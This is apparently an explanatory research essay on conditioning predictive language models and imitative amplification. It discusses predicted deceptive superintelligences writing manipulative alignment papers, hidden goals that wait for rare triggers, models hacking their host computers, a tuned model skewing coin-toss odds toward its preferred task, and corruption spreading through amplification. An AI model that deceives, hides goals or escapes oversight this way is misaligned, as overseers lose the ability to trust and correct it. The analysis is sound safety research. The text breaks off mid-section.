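Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor could come to believe its data come from a simulation, which they call anthropic capture. It might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly alter the simulated world. A future hostile AI could try to induce this belief by running many simulations of the predictor.

Whether this could work depends on how the model represents its camera, the process that turns the world into its data. It might represent the camera as a specific physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A simulated copy of those websites would be a different camera, so its output would not affect the model's predictions. Alternatively, the model might treat its camera as unknown and consider every data stream that fits its data so far. Solomonoff induction does this, and so would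 any Cartesian learner. Simulated cameras fit the data as well as real ones, so such a model has to give them some probability.

Both models could make identical predictions throughout training, so developers can't tell from a low training loss which one they have. Hubinger and colleagues think the simplest way for a model to represent its camera is probably to consider all data streams, because representing a physical camera requires storing some information about which processes count. They add that one of the simplest ways for a model to avoid anthropic capture is to be a deceptive agent, which would be worse. Such an agent doesn't need a fixed view of its camera, because it can work out at any moment which answer would bring it the most power. As a partial remedy, they suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, so that the real camera takes little information to describe.

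A model might also never consider simulations, since doing so doesn't improve its training score. Hubinger and colleagues think it would consider them anyway if it learned a general method of searching for explanations, because simulations would turn up as a side effect. One reader saw a tension between this and their view that predicting text gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation. Hubinger replied that such knowledge helps with prediction, for instance by letting a model work out how people selected its training data, but helps less than it would if the model were trained to act in the world.

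Conditioning can't remove the belief. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the data come from a simulation, $R$ the hypothesis that they come from the real world, and $o$ an observation that the user puts in the prompt. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid o)}{P(R\mid o)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(o\mid S)}{P(o\mid R)}$$

A simulation can show anything that a camera can show in the real world. If both are equally likely to produce $o$, the last fraction is one and the probability the model assigns to a simulation doesn't change. An unlikely observation can raise that probability. Suppose it starts at one in a million, and the user conditions on a true random number generator producing a convenient result that has a one in $2^{20}$ chance of occurring. If simulators would arrange that result half the time, the probability of a simulation rises to about 34%.

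Ordinary prompts are safer, but they produce ordinary answers, and users condition the model to get better ones. A prompt set in the past can make it less likely that an AI wrote the predicted text, but it doesn't make a simulation less likely. The prior probability the model assigns to a simulation therefore limits how unusual a prompt can safely be, and users can't lower that probability by choosing a different prompt.

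For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues turn to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. They think only interpretability tools, not theoretical analysis, can show how a model gets from its representation of the world to its predictions. Such a tool might detect reasoning about simulators while the model answers a particular prompt. Showing that no prompt would lead to such reasoning would be much harder, and would probably require a nearly complete explanation of how the model works.

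## How a conditioned predictive model comes to predict a misaligned AI

An unusual prompt can lead a model to predict what a hostile AI would write, even if the model's predictions don't account for the possibility that it is in a simulation. The AI only has to be a plausible author of the text in the ordinary world that the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that only predicts could cause an existential catastrophe in this way, and much of their 2023 paper is about how to avoid it.

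Users can give a model observations, but they can't set the facts behind them. A team that wants the model to produce a good alignment paper can supply a title, a date, a web address and some admiring reviews, but it can't stipulate that careful people wrote the paper, so the model has to infer the author.

### Strong work as evidence of an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inference with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, chess programs were so far ahead of people that a strong enough game was almost certainly the work of an AI. The same moves could have come from people in 1990 and from an AI in 2022.

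Mathematics has since changed in the same way. In 2022, a correct proof of a famous open conjecture would have been evidence of a brilliant human mathematician. In 2026, AI systems proved several major open results, so a model trained on text from that year has good reason to attribute the next such proof to an AI.

An early model has already predicted text by an AI author. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article and credited "an AI writer" at the end. When they moved the author line to the top, the model filled in "Sophia" instead. The model may have changed its prediction after processing its own prose, or it may have learned that closing credits of this sort usually belong to AI-written articles. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this version, which could have biased it towards AI authors.

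As AI systems write more of the internet, any given document is more likely to come from one. As the systems improve, this becomes especially true of the best documents, which are the ones users want. The danger comes from text that a hostile AI would have a reason to write, such as an alignment plan that people would rely on. Other AI authors can be harmless, as a chess program is to people who study its games.

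### How a merely predicted AI could affect the real world

Suppose a deceptive superintelligence might exist two years from now. If it publishes a paper on alignment, that paper becomes part of the future that people today may ask a model to predict. The AI could therefore influence people in its own past, without sending anything back in time, by writing text that would manipulate them if their model predicted it. Many hostile AIs might not do this, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that it is enough that some would and that the model's predictions take this into account.

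*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) illustrates the AI's motive with a story. An AI has secretly taken over its world and spends a thousand years getting people to produce fake alignment research. This takes little of its resources, because it controls whole galaxies. It suspects that it exists only in someone's prediction, or that people in other worlds, where it doesn't exist, are asking a model for exactly this research. If those people run the code it has written, it gains influence over their world. Christiano's simulators have much the same plan, but this AI doesn't need to reproduce anyone else's data, because the people it hopes to influence are already trying to predict its world.

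The model itself need not be superintelligent, because even a rough guess at a manipulative paper could manipulate people. It only needs to represent the possibility that superintelligent AIs could exist and do dangerous things, and it doesn't need examples of them in its training data. A good predictor assigns a small probability to such an AI having written part of the data, and that probability rises when a user supplies something that people were unlikely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict hostile superintelligences before any exist.

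The model's abilities still limit the harm. If it can't construct a subtly flawed alignment plan, it can't produce one by predicting an author who could, so the danger should grow with the model's abilities.

### The baseline probability

How unlikely does an observation have to be before a deceptive AI becomes the best explanation? Let $m$ be the baseline probability, which is the probability the model gives to a deceptive AI already existing that could fake whatever the user conditions on. Let $h$ be the probability of the observation if there is no such AI and people have to produce it themselves. If the AI would be certain to produce the observation, Bayes' rule gives

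$$P(\text{deceptive author}\mid\text{observation})=\frac{m}{m+h(1-m)}$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If people had a one in 1,000 chance of producing the observation, the probability of a deceptive author is about 9%. If they had a one in 100,000 chance, that probability is about 91%. The two explanations are about equally probable when $h$ equals $m$. The last column of the table shows the results if the AI had only a one in ten chance of producing the observation.

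| Chance that people produce the observation | Deceptive author, if the AI can fake anything | Deceptive author, if the AI succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 50% |

The baseline in this example is invented. Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate the real one, but they expect it could be quite high by the time anyone has a model this capable, if only because nobody can be sure what other AI laboratories have built. The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities rather than the users'. A team might condition on a nuclear war because it thinks one fairly likely, while the model, based on its information about international politics, assigns one a probability near zero. The team would then be conditioning on a much less probable observation than it realised.

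The calculation by james.lucassen and evhub also shows why anyone would take the risk. Suppose an alignment plan has a 10% chance of working if people simply carry it out. They could instead condition a model on the plan having worked and read the resulting paper. With a baseline of 1%, the chance that the paper is honest is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.1}{0.99\times 0.1+0.01}\approx 91\%$$

which is far better than 10%. In general, if the plan's chance of success is $c$, the prediction does better whenever $c<(1-2m)/(1-m)$. With a baseline of 1%, that covers any plan with less than about a 99% chance. With a baseline of 50% or more, it covers none.

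james.lucassen and evhub get this favourable result by assuming that the model predicts extremely well and that an honest paper would solve the problem. The comparison also counts all failures as equal, although a plan that fails in the open may leave people free to try another, while a manipulative paper may not. They add that going near the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's estimates. With a baseline of one in 10,000, a one in 100,000 observation leaves a 9% chance of an honest author, so it could appeal only to a team whose chances were otherwise worse than that.

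### Whether the AI could fake any observation

All of these figures, except those in the table's last column, depend on the assumption that the AI knows what users will condition on and can arrange it. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor of the 2023 paper, was struck on rereading the 2022 essay by how much its argument depends on this assumption. If the AI has to guess and usually guesses wrong, an unlikely observation is much weaker evidence of its presence.

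Jermyn suggested making it harder for the AI to guess which event the team will condition on. The team could list many equally helpful events, such as 1,000 weather patterns that would each push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction, and pick one at random. Lucassen replied with a smaller example, in which four helpful events each have a probability of one eighth and can't happen together. If they could, the AI could arrange all of them without guessing. The AI guesses the team's choice one time in four, so observing the chosen event doubles the odds of a deceptive AI. But conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of one half, also doubles the odds, so choosing at random gains nothing.

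Jermyn accepted this and concluded that one should condition on the least specific observation that serves the purpose. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea entirely.

The exchange weakens the case for random choice as a remedy but doesn't support the original assumption. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the assumption isn't fully true and that users benefit when it fails. If the AI matches the observation only some of the time, users can condition on correspondingly less probable observations at the same risk. Users can't escape the problem altogether by conditioning on something no AI could control, such as the output of a quantum random number generator, because the model gets only a report of that output. An AI could have hacked the device or tricked people into trusting a fake one.

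### Fiction, jokes and prompts

The formula also compares only two explanations, and a prompt usually has more. The title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could belong to a serious book or an April Fools' Day post, and a model that predicts the post will write a joke. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a minor problem because users can add observations until only the serious reading is left. For example, they could show that the textbook is still online weeks later, with news reports about it and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who checked it.

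This remedy makes the larger problem worse, because an AI that can fake a textbook can presumably fake the news reports too. Suppose the title alone had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing without a deceptive AI, mostly as parody, and requiring the extra evidence reduces that to one in 100,000. With the same baseline as before, the probability of a deceptive author rises from 9% to 91%.

A model might also detect that its input is a prompt rather than a real document. Users can't always invent documents that would pass as real, because some things, such as the prime factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. The model might then predict how a person would continue writing the prompt. This would make the model more useless than dangerous, and developers have commercial reasons to fix the problem.

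### Predictions that are safe only if the future is safe

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a model that predicts the future accurately will predict the writing of hostile AIs if the world is on course to build them. If the world is on course to avoid them, the model's predictions are fairly safe, but people need them less. Conditioning would therefore do nothing to reduce the overall risk without some way around this problem.

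One possible way to avoid this problem is to ask the model what a brilliant paper published today would contain. Current models may already assume that text comes from the present. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its judgments were inconsistent, though. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted reports of snow in New York in July. Their best guess was that the models treated text from the future as fiction. If developers want real forecasts, they could train on documents in date order, or label every document with its true date and address.

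But setting the prediction in the present is safer only for requests that someone could plausibly fulfil now. A full solution to alignment is less likely to appear overnight than over ten years, so conditioning on one appearing today lowers $h$ sharply. The model might infer a slightly different present in which alignment research is further along, which would limit how strange its explanations become, but nobody has shown that models do this reliably.

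### Choosing a different world to predict

Most of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues consider involve choosing a world in which hostile AIs are less likely. A user could condition the model on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare, or a nuclear war that leaves enough alignment researchers alive to keep working. The researchers in that world would have to write down a solution but wouldn't need to be able to use it, because the people reading the prediction can.

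To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the baseline is one in 10,000, there is a 20% chance that a new deceptive AI will appear within ten years and fake an alignment solution, and people otherwise have a 5% chance of finding a real one. After the disaster, the chance of a new deceptive AI drops to 0.1%.

| Condition | Already existing AI | New AI | People | Share for deceptive AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
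| A solution within ten years | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 83% |
| A disaster with 1% probability, then a solution | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 18% |
| A disaster with 0.01% probability, then a solution | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 | 95% |

Conditioning on a fairly likely disaster helps a lot because it removes most of the new AIs, but conditioning on a very unlikely one is worse than conditioning on no disaster. No observation about the future can remove an AI that already exists. That AI can fake both the disaster and the solution, so its weight stays at 0.0001 while the weight of the human explanation shrinks.

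Predicting the past lowers the baseline probability that a superintelligence already exists. A model trained only on documents from 2015, for example, would assign this a very low probability. But it would have less training data, and none of it would cover later research. If developers instead train on recent documents and then condition on a different past, the condition contradicts the training data. The data show that no nuclear war took place in 2020, so the model may treat a report of one as fiction or manipulation. If the model's predictions account for its own existence, it might also predict that every history leads to its creation, and so to a world with powerful AI.

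A user could also accept that the author will be an AI and try to make it a friendly one, for example by conditioning on all the major laboratories having adopted a safe design. With a baseline of 0.0001 and a human probability of 0.00001, the formula gives a 91% probability that the author is deceptive. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.001 to an honest AI having produced the text, the probability of a deceptive author falls to about 9%.

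The events of 2026 strengthen this remedy for some tasks. A model trained on reports of many correct AI-written proofs can attribute the next one to a benign AI. Alignment is a harder case because people can't check a proposed solution as decisively as they can check a proof or a chess game.

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Users have to know which design is safe, and if they knew that, they could build it. Conditioning might still supply better coordination or more testing than the real world would. Users could also condition on reports that a technique worked. These reports raise the probability the model assigns to the technique working, unless that probability is already near zero, in which case they suggest an error or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in conditioning on friendly AI as a backstop, in case an attempt to rule out AIs by conditioning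 doesn't fully succeed.

Users might instead ask the model how to condition it. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so the model has less reason to predict that an AI wrote the answer. But it could still predict an answer written by a misaligned AI, and there might be no safe way to condition the model.

### Splitting the work into parallel runs

Asking for less at a time keeps each observation more probable. Suppose a project needs two independent results, and people have a one in 1,000 chance of producing each. If the baseline chance of a deceptive author is one in 10,000, asking for both results in a single prompt raises it to 99%. If users request them in separate runs and combine them by hand, the chance of a deceptive author in at least one run is about 17%. This works only for research that divides into independent pieces, because feeding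 one run's output into the next would make the combined observation as improbable as before.

The risk also accumulates over repeated runs. If each run has a probability $p$ of predicting a deceptive author, users can expect about $1/p$ runs before the first failure. At 9% per run, that is 11 runs, and the chance of at least one failure in those 11 is about 65%. Taking the majority view of many answers would help if a single bad answer did no harm, but the predicted AI might, for example, try to hack the computer the model runs on.

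Repeated runs add less risk if their outcomes are correlated. Users may be unsure whether deceptive AIs are likely while the model is nearly certain one way or the other. In that case, every run predicts the same kind of author, and later runs add little risk beyond the first. james.lucassen and evhub point out that a deceptive AI could prevent this by leaving no trace on the internet, which could keep the model uncertain about whether the AI exists. Each run would then carry a separate risk.

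### Changing the data

Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data. The model might then learn that the text it predicts never comes from an AI, and predict only human authors even in a world full of AIs. One objection is that the filter has to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that gets through contradicts the rule the model is supposed to learn. Another is that developers can't control which rule the model actually learns. A third, which Hubinger and colleagues consider possibly fatal, is that a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter.

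A different kind of filter would remove the information that leads the model to assign a high probability to deceptive AIs. This lowers the baseline directly, but as james.lucassen and evhub note, it also makes the model less capable. A model with little information about AI would be poorly suited to predicting AI research.

A third proposal leaves the data alone and restricts the output to proofs that a computer can check. The computer would reject a wrong proof no matter who the predicted author was. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people know how to verify almost nothing that they want from a powerful AI, and because a harmful message might still reach whoever reads the proof. The proposal is therefore better suited to pure mathematics than to planning how to govern AI.

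### Asking for less

Finally, Hubinger and colleagues recommend requesting work just at the limit of what the model can do. Users would write a series of increasingly improbable prompts, measure the quality of the answers, and go no further once the quality stops improving. If a model can produce only a mediocre alignment paper, a prompt that announces a full solution adds risk without improving the result.

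Even a very capable model is limited in what it can produce by predicting human work. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve in ideal conditions over perhaps five years, beyond which no human author is plausible. This limit is more restrictive now than it was in 2023. A model that accurately predicted human work on a problem that AI systems solved in 2026, after people had failed for decades, might well have produced another failed attempt.

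Restraint also works only if everyone practices it. Training a model is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing. One member of a careful team might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receive a manipulative answer. Less careful competitors could do the same with their own models. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with their approach. They add that acting on a model's advice can raise the risk. If people do many strange things because a model suggested them, the world looks more like one that a hidden AI controls, and the next model will assign a higher baseline probability to that possibility.

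None of the remedies removes the risk, and several conflict with each other. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that careful conditioning was the safest known way to get AI to do work up to the level of the best humans. That judgement depends on the model being a predictor.

### Whether fine-tuned models are still predictors

Most people now use language models that developers have trained well beyond prediction. Developers turn these models into assistants largely through reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Someone could object that such a model no longer predicts what any author would write and only produces whatever earned reward, so the argument about hidden authors no longer applies.

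Hubinger and colleagues considered this possibility in 2023. They called the opposing view the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its outputs. According to the hypothesis, the tuned model is still a predictor and behaves as if it had received a particular prompt. They found the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

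The best theoretical support comes from work by Korbak and colleagues (2022). Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original predictions. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original probability of an output $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Fully successful training would give

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the reward act like very strong evidence. If the hypothesis is right, strong reinforcement learning could favour a deceptive author for the same reason an improbable prompt does.

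Real training falls short of this ideal. Tuned models often settle on a narrow set of outputs and neglect others that would score equally well, which the formula doesn't predict. Developers also can't tell from the reward alone which condition it imposes, because the same rewarded answers can fit both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

Training might also turn the predictor into an agent. Predicting people who pursue goals requires some internal machinery for planning, and reinforcement learning could make that machinery control the model's own outputs. Alternatively, a network that has a basic goal and works out what earns reward might be simpler than one that stores a detailed description of the right helpful character.

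Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file rather than writing a poem, much as a model trained only to predict text would. They count this against the idea that tuning has installed an agent whose own goals operate everywhere.

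Another test pointed to the opposite conclusion. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks: a simple calculation about dice for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the message, it consistently favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while the original model that Anthropic had tuned to make it stayed near 50%. An accurate predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land on the side that leads to a preferred task, so tuning had changed more than the choice of character.

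Because of such results, Marks and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning is only conditioning, but they don't conclude that the tuned model is an independent agent. The simplest explanation may be that training makes a small change to the predictor, comparable to adding a content filter. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training adds a crude mechanism for switching between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no single character wanted it.

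In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger separates the effect of prediction from the effect of later training. He had once put the chance that scaling up prediction alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model at 5% to 10%, but he lowered it to between 1% and 5% after several years in which larger models remained predictors. He thinks that modest amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character that the predictor could already represent, and that this still largely describes current models.

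That view restates the 2023 argument with reward in place of the prompt. Hubinger imagines four characters a model could adopt: a limited AI and a superintelligent AI, each in an aligned and a misaligned version. The limited ones come from fiction about AI, and the superintelligent ones from the model's guess at how real superintelligences would behave. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training selects a limited character. As the model improves, the superintelligent characters earn more reward, so training favours them. A misaligned one would hide its aims much better than the models whose crude misbehaviour researchers have detected so far.

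Hubinger worries more about extended training on tasks such as running a company, where long-term success rewards gathering resources and influence. He expects that enough of this training would produce coherent agents that are no longer well described as a collection of predicted characters. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for such traits, so developers are unlikely ever to apply enough selection to overcome models' initial benign tendencies. Marks and colleagues likewise report that the character-based view did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, although developers greatly increased this kind of training that year. They still expect that much more of it could make the view less reliable.

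The objection therefore offers little reassurance. If a tuned model has stopped being a predictor, careful prompts can no longer make it safe, because an agent can pursue its goal under any prompt. If it is still a predictor, Hubinger and colleagues recommend having it predict people and warn against asking it to predict an AI, yet developers teach nearly every assistant that it is an AI. They have a good reason, since an assistant that predicted a helpful person would tell users it was human. But the assistant's character then draws on whatever the model has learned about AIs. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

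## What happens when the learner imitates AI-assisted deliberation

Imitative amplification follows the advice to predict people, but from the second round of training onwards, those people write every training answer with help from an earlier model.

### One round of training

Suppose an engineer has to say whether a footbridge design is safe. In round $n$, she splits the question into five parts, such as how much weight the deck will carry and how the steel behaves in frost. She puts each part to $M_{n-1}$, the model from the previous round, reads the five replies and writes her own answer. The trainers collect many questions and answers of this kind and train a new model, $M_n$, to minimise

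$$L_n=-\mathbb{E}\,\log_2 M_n(a\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is the answer the person gave with help from $M_{n-1}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training questions. In the next round, the engineer consults $M_n$ instead.

A model gets the lowest loss by giving each answer, including bad ones, the same probability that the assisted person would. If the assistant's advice leads the engineer to approve a dangerous bridge 1% of the time, a perfect $M_n$ will also approve it 1% of the time. The trainers usually have no independent answer to compare with the engineer's, because Christiano and colleagues designed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

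Suppose training is perfect and the engineer works alone in the first round. $M_1$ then answers like one person, and $M_2$ answers like a person with five helpers, or six people in all. $M_3$ answers like 31 people, $M_4$ like 156 and $M_5$ like 781. If the rounds never end, the limit is HCH, which contains only people.

The trainers never assemble such a tree, though. In round five, one engineer does the work of the person at the top, and five replies from $M_4$ replace the work of the other 780 people. Those replies are as good as human work only if $M_4$ copied its target faithfully, and that target already included $M_3$'s work.

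### The case for a tree of people

In a 2020 post, Hubinger defended imitative amplification based on its ideal limit. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. For imitative amplification, the optimum is HCH, provided that the trainers keep enlarging the set of questions. HCH amounts to many people with careful instructions, such as not to run arbitrary computer programs, and Hubinger thinks such a group has a strong claim to being aligned.

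He contrasts this with approval-based amplification and debate. Approval-based amplification trains a model to give answers that an assisted person would rate highly. In the limit, it produces a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, and people's approval is easy to game. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In the limit, they play a game of persuasion at a superhuman level, which nobody knows how to analyse.

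One commenter objected that no loss function could meet Hubinger's definition, because for any model with perfect loss, there is another that gives the same answers but first hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. Under that reading, a loss function could meet the definition, but real trainers score only the written answers.

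Other replies concerned HCH itself. One commenter noted that societies also consist of people, yet often do things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its members follow an instruction to answer only arithmetic questions, so the claim means little unless HCH is also useful. Hubinger agreed that the claim makes sense only for particular people with particular instructions. He expects a carefully instructed HCH to be too weak to compete with other systems, but not hostile.

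Another worry was that people in the tree might be able to solve some problems only by searching for the answer they would approve of most. For example, they might need such a search to find better ways of splitting up questions than people use now. This kind of search would bring back the gaming of approval that imitation was supposed to avoid.

The most important objection for actual training is about the model's capacity. According to one commenter, Christiano thought imitation would have serious problems once the assisted person became too capable for the model in training to imitate. After that point, even the lowest loss the model can reach is far from perfect, so the properties of HCH are no longer a good guide to the model's behavior. Two models could have the same loss even if one makes harmless mistakes and the other makes dangerous ones.

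### When an assistant's goals are worth modelling

To predict the engineer's answers, $M_n$ has to account for the assistant's influence on them. If the assistant has no goals, a good model of its replies is enough, and adding goals would make that model longer without making it more accurate. Modelling goals is useful when they explain how the assistant will answer new questions.

Suppose that $M_{n-1}$ secretly favours whichever of two equally good designs requires more computers, and that the engineer always takes its advice. A learner that has only memorised its choices for bridges and dams has to give each design 50% for the first tunnel, so it loses one bit, while a learner that represents the preference loses almost nothing. If representing the preference takes 200 bits, the smaller losses make up for this after about 200 such questions.

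The engineer's own judgement makes the assistant's preference less visible in her answers. If her answers match that preference only three quarters of the time, representing it saves the learner about 0.19 bits per question, and it takes about 1,060 questions to save as many bits as the representation uses.

This calculation covers only goals that affect the training answers. If the assistant behaves perfectly during training and waits for a rare event before acting on its preference, its answers are the same as an honest assistant's. Log loss then doesn't reward $M_n$ for representing the preference, and imitation might remove it by copying only the answers. The preference could still survive if an agent that has it is the simplest explanation for such competent answers, or if the answers carry traces of it that readers don't notice. Experiments on traits passed between models suggest that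 such traces are possible.

$M_n$ will probably need some ability to model goals anyway, because people have goals too. One commenter on Christiano's proposals noted that a predictor wouldn't have enough compute to simulate a person in full detail. It might instead infer the person's goal and use its own planning ability to predict their plan. The commenter added that nobody could trust these predictions without understanding how the predictor plans. The same ability would let $M_n$ predict a hostile assistant's plans.

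### Where a hostile answer could come from

$M_n$ could give a hostile answer for three different reasons:

- It attributes its training answers to a misaligned AI that had no part in them, and predicts what that AI would write next.
- Its own prior gives weight to simulators, who choose what it predicts at an important moment.
- An earlier assistant really did corrupt the answers, and $M_n$ copies them accurately.

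These three problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. If every earlier assistant had been honest, the third problem would disappear, but the other two could remain. Even if the learner had a perfect prior and knew exactly who wrote its data, it would still copy a corrupt assistant.

### Attributing the answers to another AI

Hubinger and colleagues see two problems with training a predictive model on its own outputs. It makes the model more likely to predict an AI rather than a human, and more likely to predict itself. A model that predicts itself has no definite target, because whatever it outputs is a correct prediction of what it would output.

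Repeatedly feeding a model's outputs back into its prompts also makes the history they imply less likely. Suppose a team asks a model to predict a year of research, puts the result into a new prompt as if it already existed, and asks for another year. A year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and each repetition adds another sudden leap. If each leap makes an honest history ten times less probable, after four leaps it is no more probable than a deceptive AI with a baseline probability of one in 10,000.

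Hubinger and colleagues note that this can't continue forever, because the model will eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictive model like itself produced the research. They still consider that conclusion dangerous, because the model may not expect the most likely predictor of this kind to be aligned. They think this problem rules out most methods that feed one run's output into another.

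They also defend imitative amplification. In this case the strange history is true, because a person really did consult an earlier model. If $M_n$ infers this and predicts what the whole training procedure will eventually produce, it gives answers that the trainers would have obtained anyway by running more rounds. Those answers should be no worse than amplification's, and they might speed up training. If so, anyone who already considers amplification safe has no additional reason to worry about a model that predicts its outcome.

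The defence fails if $M_n$ predicts anything other than the result of the procedure. A hostile superintelligence could pretend to be part of an amplification process, and its text might look just like a genuine record. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a single model predicting such text instead could corrupt the entire procedure. Any other model predicting the final result would then have to take the hostile author into account. Truthful labels on the training data would make this mistake less likely, but a model could still assign some probability to the labels being fake.

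The defence also fails if early guesses about the final result change that result. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people always split questions into strictly simpler ones, without loops or endless deferrals, the ideal limit has only one consistent set of answers. But people may not always split questions this way, and real training stops at a finite depth.

Suppose the engineer faces a yes-or-no question that she can't split into smaller ones. She asks the assistant three times, in separate sessions, and reports the majority answer. If the assistant says yes 55% of the time, the majority says yes about 57% of the time, and the next model learns to say yes with that probability. After seven rounds, the probability of a yes is 98%. If the first assistant had said yes 45% of the time, it would be 2%. The final answer therefore depends on which way the first model happened to lean. If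 early models instead chose whichever answers made the world easiest to predict, their predictions would be self-fulfilling, and Hubinger and colleagues think the results could be highly unsafe.

They think imitative amplification could conceivably overcome these difficulties, but they are pessimistic overall about using such approaches with predictive models. The defence is sound but limited, because it replaces the question of what $M_n$ predicts with the question of whether amplification is safe, which depends largely on what happens to errors between rounds.

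### Simulators in the learner's prior

Simulators could supply a false answer without a corrupt assistant, even if people wrote all the training data. If trained networks have a prior that gives weight to simulators, that prior matters most on questions unlike those in training, where the data constrain the answer least.

This seems to conflict with Hubinger's claim that the optimum of imitative amplification is HCH. In another exchange, a commenter suggested that a malign universal prior would be an inner alignment failure, meaning that the trainers asked for an unbiased predictor and got something else. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that reaching the lowest possible loss on a prediction task should require something like Bayesian inference from the universal prior, so if that inference is malign, the trainers got what they asked for.

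Both claims can be true because they concern different amounts of data. If the data covers every question, the prior no longer matters and the optimum is HCH, but with limited data the best available predictor still relies on its prior for the questions the data doesn't cover. Hubinger acknowledged in his 2020 post that finite data sets don't provide good guarantees.

Amplification also weakens a protection that ordinary prediction provides. A camera's next reading exposes a false prediction, but when $M_n$ answers one of the engineer's sub-questions, nobody scores the reply. The reply influences her answer, and the trainers then score $M_{n+1}$ against her answer. If the simulators give a false reply and it persuades her, the new training data contain the same error, so hypotheses that predicted the false answer gain weight.

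Trainers could restore some of this protection by having people answer a random sample of the sub-questions without the assistant, then scoring the model against those answers. This would work best on the easier questions, since people may be unable to answer the hardest ones reliably on their own.

### How corruption passes from round to round

Even a learner with a good prior and a correct view of its data will copy a corrupt assistant. To see how quickly the risk could grow, take the tree that $M_5$ stands in for, with five sub-questions at each node and four levels below the top. It has

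$$1+5+25+125+625=781$$

nodes. Suppose each node has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a corrupt answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.9999^{781}$, or about 7.5%. One more level brings the tree to 3,906 nodes and the chance to 32%, and another brings it to 19,531 nodes and 86%.

A corrupt node doesn't always corrupt the final answer, because the person who receives its reply may notice and discard it. Let $e$ be the chance that a node goes wrong by itself, $b$ the number of sub-questions, and $s$ the share of corrupt replies that the person fails to catch. While the probabilities are small, the chance $c_n$ that $M_n$ gives a corrupt answer is roughly

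$$c_n\approx e+b\,s\,c_{n-1}$$

As rounds are added, the chance that the final answer is corrupt levels off at $e/(1-bs)$ if $bs$ is less than one, but keeps growing if $bs$ is more than one. With five sub-questions, people have to catch more than four in every five corrupt replies to stop this growth. If they catch nine in ten, the chance levels off at about 0.02%. If they catch only half, it is 0.6% for the 781-node tree, and each additional round multiplies it by about 2.5.

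Christiano recognised this problem in 2016, arguing that a scheme based on imitation needs an explicit step to restore reliability, because reliability otherwise falls each time people combine several model answers into one. Training on approval is less exposed to rare failures. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid a terrible action. A model trained to imitate the same overseer would learn to fail 1% of the time. This counts against Hubinger's preference for imitation, although approval has the larger problem that models can learn to game it.

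### Votes and correlated failures

Christiano's remedy was to sample three copies of the model, let them discuss the question and have them vote. If one copy in 10,000 is corrupt and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupt is about three in 100 million. The benefit depends on how the failures are correlated. In each row of the table below, a node fails one time in 10,000 on average, and corrupt copies always agree with one another.

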